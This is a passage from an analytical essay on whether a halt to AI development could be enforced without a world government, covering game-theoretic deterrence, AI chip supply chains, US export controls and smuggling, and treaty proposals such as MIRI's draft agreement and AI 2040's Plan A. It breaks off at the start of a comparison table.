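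18*d* > 1, so *d* > 1/18, or about 5.6 per cent.

A state that plans to cheat until its rival catches it faces the same gain and risk in every period, so the threshold does not change. Inspectors who missed nine violations out of ten would still deter cheating.

This calculation involves no power above the two states. Each deters the other by threatening to resume the race, and the threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that races. The general claim that only a power above states can enforce promises between them is therefore false.

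The 5.6 per cent figure comes from invented payoffs and changes a lot with the assumptions. If racing alone were worth 10 per period instead of 4, the threshold would be about 39 per cent. Impatience also matters, because a leader who expects to lose office soon may care little about later periods.

| Discount factor | Chance of detection needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.6 per cent |
| 0.7 | 21 per cent |
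| 0.5 | 50 per cent |
| Below one-third | Even certain detection is not enough |

If a false alarm restarted the race in 2 per cent of periods, halting would be worth about 27 instead of 30, and the detection threshold would rise to about 8.6 per cent. The punishment also hurts the state that imposes it. After one state catches the other cheating, both would do better to forgive and halt again, but a state that expects forgiveness has less reason to comply. A milder punishment, such as racing for a few periods, would be easier to carry out but would deter less.

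### If one breakout decides everything

The repeated game assumes that the victim of cheating can still retaliate, which may not be true with AI. A breakout is a secret or open departure from an agreement to gain a lead. If a state could build a superintelligence during one undetected breakout and use it to gain lasting control, its rival could not punish it by racing afterwards.

Suppose a successful breakout gives the cheat 4 in every period from then on, a total of 40. If the rival catches it in time, the cheat gets 4 once and then has to race forever, which is worth 4 + (0.9 × 10), or 13. Keeping the agreement is still worth 30, so the chance of detection must now be above 37 per cent to deter cheating. The required chance rises with the value of a breakout, and would be above 98 per cent if control of the world were worth 1,000 in total.

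Each government must also consider that its rival may be making the same calculation. If it thinks the rival might break out first, keeping the agreement is worth less than 30, and it has more reason to cheat. Fear of losing control of AI reduces the incentive to cheat, because a government that expects to lose control of a superintelligence doesn't expect to win by building one. A halt is therefore hardest to keep when governments believe both that superintelligence would be decisive and that they could control it.

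A world government would not automatically solve this problem. If it failed to notice a breakout, it would be as helpless as a rival state, since a superintelligence might defeat its army too. It would have an advantage only if it could detect breakouts sooner, act faster, or owned the chips, as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed for uranium. Much depends on the response window, the time a state has to respond to a rival's breakout before it becomes decisive. If building a secret data centre and training a superintelligence took two years and the rival found out after six months, it would have eighteen months to respond. The repeated game would then describe the situation better than the one in which a single breakout wins everything.

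### What the last two premises require

The game has only two players, so it cannot test the premise that one large holdout defeats a halt. A holdout would defeat a halt only if it could obtain enough chips to build a dangerous AI and the other states could not cut off its supply or respond in time. A country with no chip factories and no willing supplier could refuse to join without doing much harm.

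Even if large holdouts are dangerous, the authority may not need to cover every state. If only two or three states could build a dangerous system without help, an agreement between them and controls on their exports might be enough. If fifty could, any one of them could undermine the agreement, and the case for a universal authority would be much stronger.

The premise that a halt must last a long time and grow stricter holds only if the danger outlasts states' willingness to keep an agreement and the amount of hardware needed for dangerous AI keeps falling. Belrose expects a pause to become harder to enforce as training hardware gets cheaper and smaller. If a dangerous system could eventually run on equipment in a garage, inspectors would have to watch individuals as well as governments.

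Bostrom describes how far such policing might go if individuals could easily cause mass destruction. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. The Orwellian name is deliberate. A computer would analyse the recordings, and officers would step in when it found something suspicious. Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person per year, the system would take less than 1 per cent of world output. A halt that covers only large data centres would not need such surveillance, so the premise matters most for a halt that continues after small groups can build dangerous AI.

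How long a halt must last depends on its purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent superintelligence for decades, while someone who wants to give safety researchers time to catch up might accept five years. A short halt would not need a permanent authority, but a fixed end date creates a problem if neither state fears a catastrophe. In the last period, neither can threaten to punish the other later, so both race. Because both expect this, neither can deter the other from racing in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so both race from the start. States could avoid this problem by agreeing to end the halt when safety research meets certain standards, as long as neither could predict when that would be.

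## How many states and how much hardware a halt would have to cover

The number of states an authority would need to cover depends first on who controls the supply of AI chips, which very few places make.

### From lithography machine to data centre

Making an AI chip starts with a lithography machine, which uses light to print a pattern on a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that use it. Each machine weighs about 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that copying the whole supply chain would take even a technologically advanced country more than a decade.

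TSMC, a Taiwanese company, uses these machines to make chips that other firms design. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's HAI institute, TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Nvidia's designs account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest.

A processor also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this by stacking memory chips. Two South Korean companies dominate the HBM market. SK Hynix has roughly 57 to 62 per cent and Samsung about 22 per cent, according to *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*, an unsigned online chart. A packaging factory then mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a silicon base with thousands of tiny wires. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. Other companies then build the chips into servers and racks.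 Going from raw silicon to a working cluster takes about four to six months.

Some of these companies could stop the growth of hardware much faster than others. If TSMC stopped making AI chips, nearly all new supply would end within months. If ASML stopped selling machines, chip factories would keep running the ones they have, so output would level off.

### Who has the compute now

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18 per cent. The American share is rising and reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news story on the same research. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weak.

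Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. American law could therefore freeze most of the stock, including many data centres that these companies run abroad.

Each country's share of AI compute may change slowly. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will have about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute, Europe 5 per cent, and all other countries except the United States 11 per cent. That would leave the United States with 69 per cent.

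### The smallest group that could stop growth

Five governments could together stop most of the growth in AI hardware: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, home to the companies that make over half the world's wafers. Taiwan alone could stop most of that growth, but only until factories elsewhere replaced TSMC's.

The five would still depend on others for materials. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, list chip metals that come from countries such as Kazakhstan, the Philippines and South Africa. They also think that states with young AI industries, including South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, may be reluctant to join an American-led regime that holds them back. South Korea's reluctance would matter more than most, because its companies make memory for AI chips.

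China is the one large state that could keep adding chips without the five. Its main chipmaker, SMIC, cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so its best factories fit about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC's. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia would produce the equivalent of 23 million. Memory limits China's output even more than SMIC's factories do. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 use a slower type of memory, and most of the rest rely on foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

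Using only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's expected output. If China's memory factories expand as fast as optimists hope, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030.

These figures give a rough idea of how long a coalition without China could enforce a halt. Suppose the five had stopped adding AI hardware at the end of 2025 and cut China off completely. The United States then had about 15 million H100-equivalents and China about 2 million. If Huawei added a million a year and other Chinese designers half a million, China would have about 6.5 million by the end of 2028, still less than half the American total. In the optimistic case for its memory industry, China would overtake the United States during 2030. A halt that began today would freeze a larger American stock, so China would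 need longer to catch up.

For a halt of three or four years, the authority would not have to cover every state, or even China. A longer halt would need China's agreement, and eventually that of any other state that learned to make advanced chips. The American government might refuse even the shorter halt, since it would have to stop adding AI hardware while China, its main rival, kept adding more.

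### Export controls as a test

US export controls are the closest real example of denying AI hardware to a great power without a world government. The US Commerce Department decides which chips and chipmaking machines companies may sell to China, and its rules also bind many foreign firms that use American technology. The controls test whether a coalition can keep chips away from a large state that wants them, but they are not a halt, because they don't limit the growth of AI hardware in the US.

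The United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019 and restricted exports of advanced chips more generally in October 2022. It widened the rules a year later and restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits.

The United States then loosened its controls, letting H20 sales resume in July 2025. In December, the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, the most powerful AI chip it had ever approved for China. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues that the controls should stay because Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia.

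New checks on customers followed in January 2026, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Chipmakers must verify their customers' identities, much as banks do, and show that those customers verify their own customers. They must certify that the sites where the chips will run are physically secure, and that nobody will disclose the internal numbers of a model trained on the chips without informing the US government. An outside laboratory must confirm that the chips are no faster than the makers report. Sellers of the H200 must also show that exports will not reduce supply to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. The Astral Codex Ten essay points out that few people noticed these rules, although they resemble controls that critics call dystopian when campaigners propose them.

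Permission to sell led to few sales at first. H200 shipments had stalled by spring 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), and Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion in a year.

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, announced a rule against this in November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies now need a licence to use advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to firms headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating there. The coalition's rules had to extend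 to countries that make no advanced AI chips, because goods could pass through them.

### How much gets through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That was about 3 per cent of the world's stock but a third of China's.

The estimate combines two approaches. The first starts with the cases that prosecutors and journalists have alleged, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then allows for false allegations and assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of diverted chips. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each is likely to sell. The approaches give middle estimates of 530,000 and 700,000, respectively, but both rely on a good deal of guesswork about undetected activity.

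Some of the alleged smuggling schemes are very large. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment holding only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

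Weak enforcement can be as damaging as clever smuggling. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) cites press reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the bureau in charge. The department blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November, after the reports appeared.

A halt on production would be easier to enforce in one respect, because smugglers could only move chips that already exist, and each missing chip would be harder to replace. Today, smugglers draw on a supply that more than doubles every year.

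### What the controls have achieved

The controls have made work harder for Chinese developers. DeepSeek, one of the best known, tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. It went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei's largest known AI data centre projects are also small by American standards. Its site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

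China has received about a seventh as much compute as the United States since 2022, yet its developers may be only about a year behind. In mid-2026, the Astral Codex Ten essay predicted that models anyone can download, most of them Chinese, would match Anthropic's leading Claude models within six to twelve months. Denying China chips has slowed its AI development but has not prevented it from obtaining advanced AI.

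China has also retaliated. In December 2024, a day after the United States restricted HBM, China banned the export to America of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, then suspended them for a year as part of a trade truce. The threat remains serious because China has some 90 per cent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires (Ruberry, 2026, *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*). But Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed as America's to disruptions in the chip supply.

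For two possible US policies, Rhodium Group modelled how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms could use, including what those firms rent abroad.

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows quickly | 2030, if it grows slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies | 7 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| Enforce strict controls on sales, smuggling and rental | 12 times | 5 times | 17 times |

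Strict enforcement of the controls has a large effect in 2027, but by 2030 the outcome depends more on China's own factories. Opponents argue that the controls make China build those factories sooner. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely policy is a muddle between strict enforcement and looser controls, partly because American officials fear Chinese retaliation. A coalition trying to enforce a halt against China would also fear retaliation, and China would have more reason to retaliate.

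### How fast a fixed cap loses its force

Even a cap that covered every state might not stay effective, because algorithmic progress lets developers get the same capability from less compute. For example, they can design models that use only some of their internal numbers for each word, or choose training data more carefully. If this progress continues, a halt would have to cover smaller and smaller collections of hardware.

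Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* still uses that figure. Gains have continued since. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, performs about as well as Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. A few tests don't prove the two models equally capable, and a smaller model doesn't always take proportionately less compute to train, but the comparison gives no sign of a slowdown.

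If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every *h* months, a training run that needs *C* today will need *C* × 2^(−*t*/*h*) after *t* months. Training Grok 4 on 100,000 H100s would probably take a few months. The table shows how many H100s could train an equally capable model in the same time at different rates of progress.

| Time from now | Halving every 14 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 5 months |
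|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 55,000 | 35,000 | 19,000 |
| 2 years | 30,000 | 12,500 | 3,600 |
| 5 years | 5,100 | 550 | 24 |

At the middle rate, the job would fit into eight racks after five years. Few inspectors would have trouble finding 100,000 chips, but eight racks could be in any office building. (How inspectors might look for them is a separate question.)

Grok 4 is already in public use, so it matters more when a permitted cluster could train something dangerous. If that would take *k* times as much compute as the largest permitted run, and the compute needed halves every *h* months, the cap lasts *h* × log₂*k* months. With a halving time of eight months, it would last a little over two years if *k* is 10, and nearly seven years if *k* is 1,000. Nobody knows *k*, which is why some advocates want to stop as early as possible.

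These calculations probably overstate the speed of progress under a halt. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and they would have less compute for those experiments than if the stock kept growing. Past rates of progress also come from a period when investment was rising rapidly.

At the middle rate, governments would have to lower the cap by about 65 per cent a year to hold capability steady. By contrast, Epoch AI found that a fixed limit on training compute in a growing industry would cover more and more models unless governments raised it.

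Lowering the cap would make cheating more valuable. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is half a per cent of a world stock of 20 million. After three annual cuts of 65 per cent, the legal stock would be about 900,000, and the same cluster would equal 11 per cent of it. A state that hid a few chips would have a real advantage, so inspectors would have to be much more thorough than at the start.

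### Restricting research or publishing it

Governments could try to slow algorithmic progress. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests making it illegal to publish certain AI research or run certain experiments, and estimates that only hundreds or perhaps a few thousand people have the skills to make major advances. It predicts that some would carry on in secret, but more slowly without funding or colleagues. Such a ban would be far more intrusive than counting chips, because it would extend control from factories to what scientists may study and write.

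In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by six researchers who want to delay superintelligence until 2040, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. Under this "Plan A", all AI research becomes public so that governments can see what developers are doing. A critic in the online discussion of the scenario objects that limiting giant clusters might not be enough if researchers could keep sharing better algorithms, since modest hardware could then become dangerous.

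*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, another discussion of the scenario, includes the reply that sudden jumps to designs needing far less compute than the leading models seem to be rare. That makes a surprise less likely, but if the compute needed kept halving steadily, it would fall just as far within a few years. A five-year halt might require inspections of only large and medium-sized data centres. A halt lasting decades would also have to control research, or eventually police very small amounts of hardware, unless algorithmic progress reached a limit.

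### Phones and laptops

People also own billions of devices that no rule about AI chips would cover. *AI 2040* estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, according to the Astral Codex Ten essay. Linking them would be very difficult, because home internet connections are far slower than the cables inside a data centre. The largest successful training run across separate locations has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips. The essay concludes that even the Chinese government could not use so many devices in secret.

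The loophole would grow if people bought many more devices, for example because AI had made the world much richer. *AI 2040* proposes two measures to use, separately or together, if production of consumer hardware is on course to reach about twice its current level: a cap with tradable permits, and a redesign of consumer chips to prevent their use in AI training. If both were used, companies could make unlimited numbers of the redesigned chips and would need permits only for the old kind. At present rates of growth, production would double by the mid-2030s. According to the essay, buyers would probably pay at most a temporary tax and would not need a licence for a laptop.

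Doubling may be the wrong trigger, however, because the estimate of 5 to 10 per cent applies to today's algorithms. If the compute required halved every eight months, that share would fall below 0.1 per cent in five years even if production stayed flat. It would still amount to millions of devices with the same slow connections between them, but criminals have secretly taken over millions of computers before, and a government could buy that many. Redesigned chips would also take years to replace the old ones, so manufacturers would need to start well before the danger was obvious.

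### Whether progress would jump when a halt ended

Belrose's warning that AI might improve too suddenly after a pause is an example of the overhang objection. The objection applies to algorithms as well as chips, because developers might be unable to use either fully until the restrictions ended.

The size of the jump depends on what the halt restricts. The Astral Codex Ten essay puts the fall in the price of chip computation at about 30 per cent a year, so after five years the same money would buy six times as much. If governments had also banned large training runs, developers would have better algorithms that they had not yet used at scale. At the middle rate, these would make each operation worth about 180 of today's, so a developer with the same budget could use nearly 1,100 times as much effective computation.

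A hardware halt without a limit on use would delay AI progress less, but it would also produce a much smaller jump when it ended. As developers found better algorithms, they would run them on their existing chips, so AI would keep improving during the halt. Only the sixfold gain from cheaper chips would be left for afterward.

Defenders of a halt reply that AI would be more advanced without one. If the stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year for five years, it would be almost 100 times as large, and developers would have used the better algorithms all along. A halt therefore delays progress, even if developers make up some of it quickly. Belrose worries about how quickly they would catch up, because people might have only months to notice and correct faults that would otherwise have appeared over several years.

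The need to make new hardware would slow the recovery somewhat. A cap in H100-equivalents leaves no stockpile of spare AI chips, so manufacturers would need months to make new ones, and data centres and power supplies for them would take longer to build. The delay would be shorter if chip factories had stayed open to make phone processors, since some could switch back to AI chips.

Governments could also lift the restrictions in stages. *AI 2040* includes a limit on AI capability that rises gradually, which would let developers use the accumulated improvements a few at a time. But this works only if the agreement lasts until the final stage. If it broke down after five years, each government would have reason to race its rivals to use all the improvements it had accumulated.

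## Agreements designed to work without a world government

Any agreement that has to last for years needs rules about who makes decisions, who may leave, and what happens to states that stay out. Two recent designs, one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one from the AI Futures Project, are detailed enough to judge by the four tests of authority: whether a state can refuse to join, whether it can leave, whether it can veto decisions, and who controls the use of force. MIRI, the Californian group where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wants AI to stop becoming more capable, while the AI Futures Project wants it to improve slowly under joint American and Chinese control.

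### What the MIRI draft would forbid

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's proposal as a complete treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. Members would promise not to build superintelligence or do anything that brings it materially closer. The treaty has no end date, and its restrictions might last for decades, until researchers had shown over several years that they could make advanced AI pursue the aims people intend.

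The draft limits how many FLOP can be used to train a model. Anyone could use up to 10²² FLOP without permission. Developers would need permission to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and anything larger would be illegal, apart from approved exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ additional FLOP.

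According to Scher and colleagues, a developer seeking permission would have to show its code and training data to the treaty's technical staff and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on-site, would then have to approve the training run in writing. The rule would apply in every member country, so a French university training a model with 10²³ FLOP would need the consent of both the US and Chinese governments.

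Members would also have 120 days to find and register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to the equipment of a well-funded university laboratory. A single standard Nvidia rack is well over this threshold. Owners would keep their chips, though they might have to move small clusters into larger monitored sites and use them remotely. They would have to give two weeks' notice and get approval before moving any of these chips.

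The limit of 16 fits the limits on training. If 16 H100s ran at half their rated speed on 8-bit operations, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. An unregistered cluster below the limit is therefore too slow to be of much use to a violator. Colossus 2 could reach 10²⁴ in about fifteen minutes, so a large site could quickly break the ban if nobody checked what it was doing.

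Better algorithms would weaken this protection. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After two years at that rate, 16 chips could train a model that would take them two years today in under three months. The draft therefore restricts research as well. Members would have to control or ban work on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, on spreading training across many small sites, and on improving AI chips. They could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue.

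Under the draft treaty, factories could keep making AI chips as long as inspectors could track the chips. The treaty's governing council could limit yearly production while still allowing replacement of old chips and "modest expansion for approved applications". The treaty would therefore mainly limit how chips are used, and it would halt hardware growth only if the council limited production to replacing old chips.

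Scher and colleagues considered going further and destroying existing chips. This would allow more time to respond to a violation, because the violator would have to rebuild its chip industry before it could train anything dangerous. They decided that the benefits of today's AI justified the extra risk of keeping the chips, provided that inspectors can track them and verify how owners use them.

### Who would govern the MIRI agreement

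The agreement would have an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could act only when both agreed. It would set policy, approve the budget and appoint the Technical Body's director. In an emergency the director could immediately change the limits on training, cluster size or research, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

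The Council could also amend the treaty for all members. Members outside the Council could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote. Scher and colleagues expect the Council might admit other states with power over AI development. The Netherlands and South Korea, for example, could ask for seats in return for controlling their exports of lithography machines and memory. But each new seat would come with a veto, making decisions harder to reach.

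A state accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order closer monitoring, demand that the state surrender hardware, or call for sanctions. Because the Council acts by consensus, it could not find the United States or China guilty without that country's agreement. It also could not order a short-notice inspection on either country's territory. The two would have to watch each other with their own intelligence services, and under the draft, both would receive everything the Technical Body learns.

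A member could leave after twelve months' notice, but it would first have to disable or hand over its registered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond the withdrawal rules they found in earlier treaties, and that penalties failed to restrain North Korea. A great power that had decided to race would be very unlikely to give up its chips first, so the requirement would mostly bind states too weak to ignore it.

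States that never joined would find it hard to get hardware. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them. Even ordinary processors, such as those in modern phones and laptops, would need authorisation if they came from factories using 28-nanometre or finer technology. Non-members could still rent AI chips in monitored data centres.

Taiwan needs separate treatment because China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

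### One agreement for two great powers, another for everyone else

For the United States and China, the MIRI agreement would be a deal between two great powers in which neither had to obey anyone except the other. Either could refuse to join or veto any later decision, and both would keep their armed forces. They could also leave, at least on paper, under the same burdensome conditions as everyone else.

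France would be in a very different position, with no veto and no vote. In the European Union, it gives up its veto in many fields but votes on the laws that bind it. France could refuse to join the agreement, but it would then lose most of its access to chips, and the agreement would still authorise members to use force, as a last resort, if France tried to build superintelligence. If it joined, it could leave only by giving up its AI hardware.

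The agreement would not be a world government, because France would keep control of every subject other than AI and there would be no central army. But a country that wanted to develop advanced AI would notice little difference. The draft avoids creating a government over the United States and China partly by giving those two countries considerable authority over everyone else.

Scher and colleagues include every other country because they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that somebody else would catch up perhaps two years into a joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement. The second estimate may be too low, because the five governments that could stop most hardware growth already control nearly everything an outsider would need, and new chip industries take a long time to build. A treaty lasting decades would still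 have to deal with them eventually.

### Plan A would let hardware grow

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" between the two countries. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast, and assumes that the American government makes good choices while other governments behave as the project thinks they really would.

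Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write some of the scenario, describes how the deal would work. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other side can audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

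The missing 1.5 per cent would still amount to about 30,000 H100-equivalents in China and 225,000 in the United States, based on the chips in each country at the end of 2025. At their rated speed, the missing American chips could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about two weeks. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project of this relative size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Buteau notes in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* that the plan depends on secret projects being slower and weaker than legal ones.

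The agreement described in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* begins with each country declaring its compute and the whole world suspending new training runs while negotiations continue. Training then resumes on the condition that companies publish their research methods. They do not publish the models themselves, because a secret project could copy a leading model and terrorists could remove its safeguards.

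In the scenario, the two governments set a ceiling on AI capability in the early 2030s and jointly raise it. Existing companies continue to train and sell models below it. In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops rising at about the level of the most gifted humans. Developers keep systems at that level inside secure data centres and use them to work out how to make more advanced AI safe, which they achieve by about 2040.

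Other countries join as what Astral Codex Ten calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They accept the rules and in return get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems, and a share of the wealth those systems create. The essay describes this offer as a kind gesture the plan does not strictly need, since no other country could do much with AI alone.

Plan A differs from a hardware halt mainly in that chips keep accumulating. According to a critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan limits one class of AI service to 100 billion H100-equivalents. That is 5,000 times the world's stock at the end of 2025. In the scenario, the American government pays every citizen a dividend tied to compute production, which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan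 to change the ending*, the economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s.

### Why Plan A does not simply stop

The AI Futures Project also considers a complete stop, which it calls Plan S. The project objects mainly that treaties do not last. The START agreements, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, ended after about thirty years. If a halt collapsed, the race would resume, perhaps at a worse time. The project thinks even a well-run stop could plausibly break down within a decade or so.

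A long delay would also help anyone with hidden chips. Astral Codex Ten adds that it would prolong other dangers that advanced AI might reduce, such as pandemics and nuclear war. On this view, governments should work to make AI safe while the agreement lasts.

Treaties have a better record than this argument suggests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted more than half a century. But Plan A makes a collapse more dangerous in one respect, because the rivals would resume racing with far more hardware than they had at the start. To counter this risk, the plan is designed so that each side could destroy the other's new data centres, or force their destruction, if the deal ended.

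According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's six authors, concludes that building more data centres is a good idea only if scaling up quickly brings large benefits, inspectors can reliably verify how owners use the chips, and both sides can count on the chips being destroyed. Halting hardware growth would also require good inspections, but mistakes would do less harm because there would be fewer chips to misuse.

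Plan A makes better use of the time if an agreement is likely to break down within ten years and moderately more capable AI would help with safety research. A halt (Plan S) is safer if the agreement could last or if each increase in capability brings serious risk. The AI Futures Project agrees that the choice depends on these conditions. It considers the best version of Plan S to be a stop of several years followed by careful progress, which is fairly close to Plan A with a longer pause at the beginning.

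### Plan A and the four tests

Plan A starts as a deal between two great powers. Either can refuse it or later leave, though leaving would mean losing much of its compute. Both keep their armed forces, and neither can raise the ceiling alone. A smaller country could also refuse, but it would gain little because the two powers would control the supply of chips.

The deal then extends beyond AI hardware to how fast and where countries' economies may grow. Astral Codex Ten explains that rapid growth could itself start an arms race. If the American and Chinese economies started equal, and America's grew by 150 per cent a year while China's grew by 100 per cent, America's would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years. The parties therefore confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all of them monitor.

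In the last step of Plan A, around 2040, governments give AI systems the final say over matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons, once people are confident that the systems are safe. Presidents and parliaments continue to make ordinary policy, but an AI could refuse an order to start a war. Different countries might have separate AI systems with different values, and these would bargain with one another. If those bargains held everywhere and no state could overrule them, the result would be very close to Bostrom's singleton. So Plan A can begin without a world government, but its last step may create something with similar powers.

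Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has since changed his mind about the first step. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who published an interview with him, he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He reasons that Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. This approach would need no international authority at first.

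### Two simpler proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), written while Miotti worked at the AI company Conjecture, proposes a much shorter treaty than MIRI's. It has the same upper limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, and requires states to regulate anything above 10²¹. But it would ban owning and using models above the upper limit, as well as training them. GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the treaty would outlaw it and nearly every leading model since. Companies could still buy as many chips as they liked, as long as governments reported where large numbers of them were.

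Miotti's treaty would take effect after only two states had ratified it, and a member could leave on six months' notice. Members would settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they chose. They would also promise to negotiate over a future agency that could adjust the limits, and Miotti leaves the agency's voting rules to those negotiations. The treaty would begin as an ordinary agreement between states, but it could become supranational if the agency's decisions bound states that disagreed with them.

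*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) focuses on making forbidden training technically impossible. Its proposed system, called a "Compute Pause Button", would combine eleven mechanisms, including limits built into chips, a global registry, identity checks on buyers, export controls and production quotas. Strict enough quotas would halt hardware growth. The proposal is meant to show what a pause would require, and it does not assume that governments are willing to adopt any of these measures.

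Under one of these mechanisms, each chip would need a renewable licence and stop working without it. Whoever issued the licences could shut down a country's AI industry without sending soldiers. The system would still be a deal between two powers if the United States and China both had to approve each licence. But an independent agency that issued them could compel countries on AI matters in a way that the IAEA and the European Union cannot.

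The four proposals ask states to give up quite different things.

| Proposal | Freedom over chips | Freedom over training and research | Control over decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
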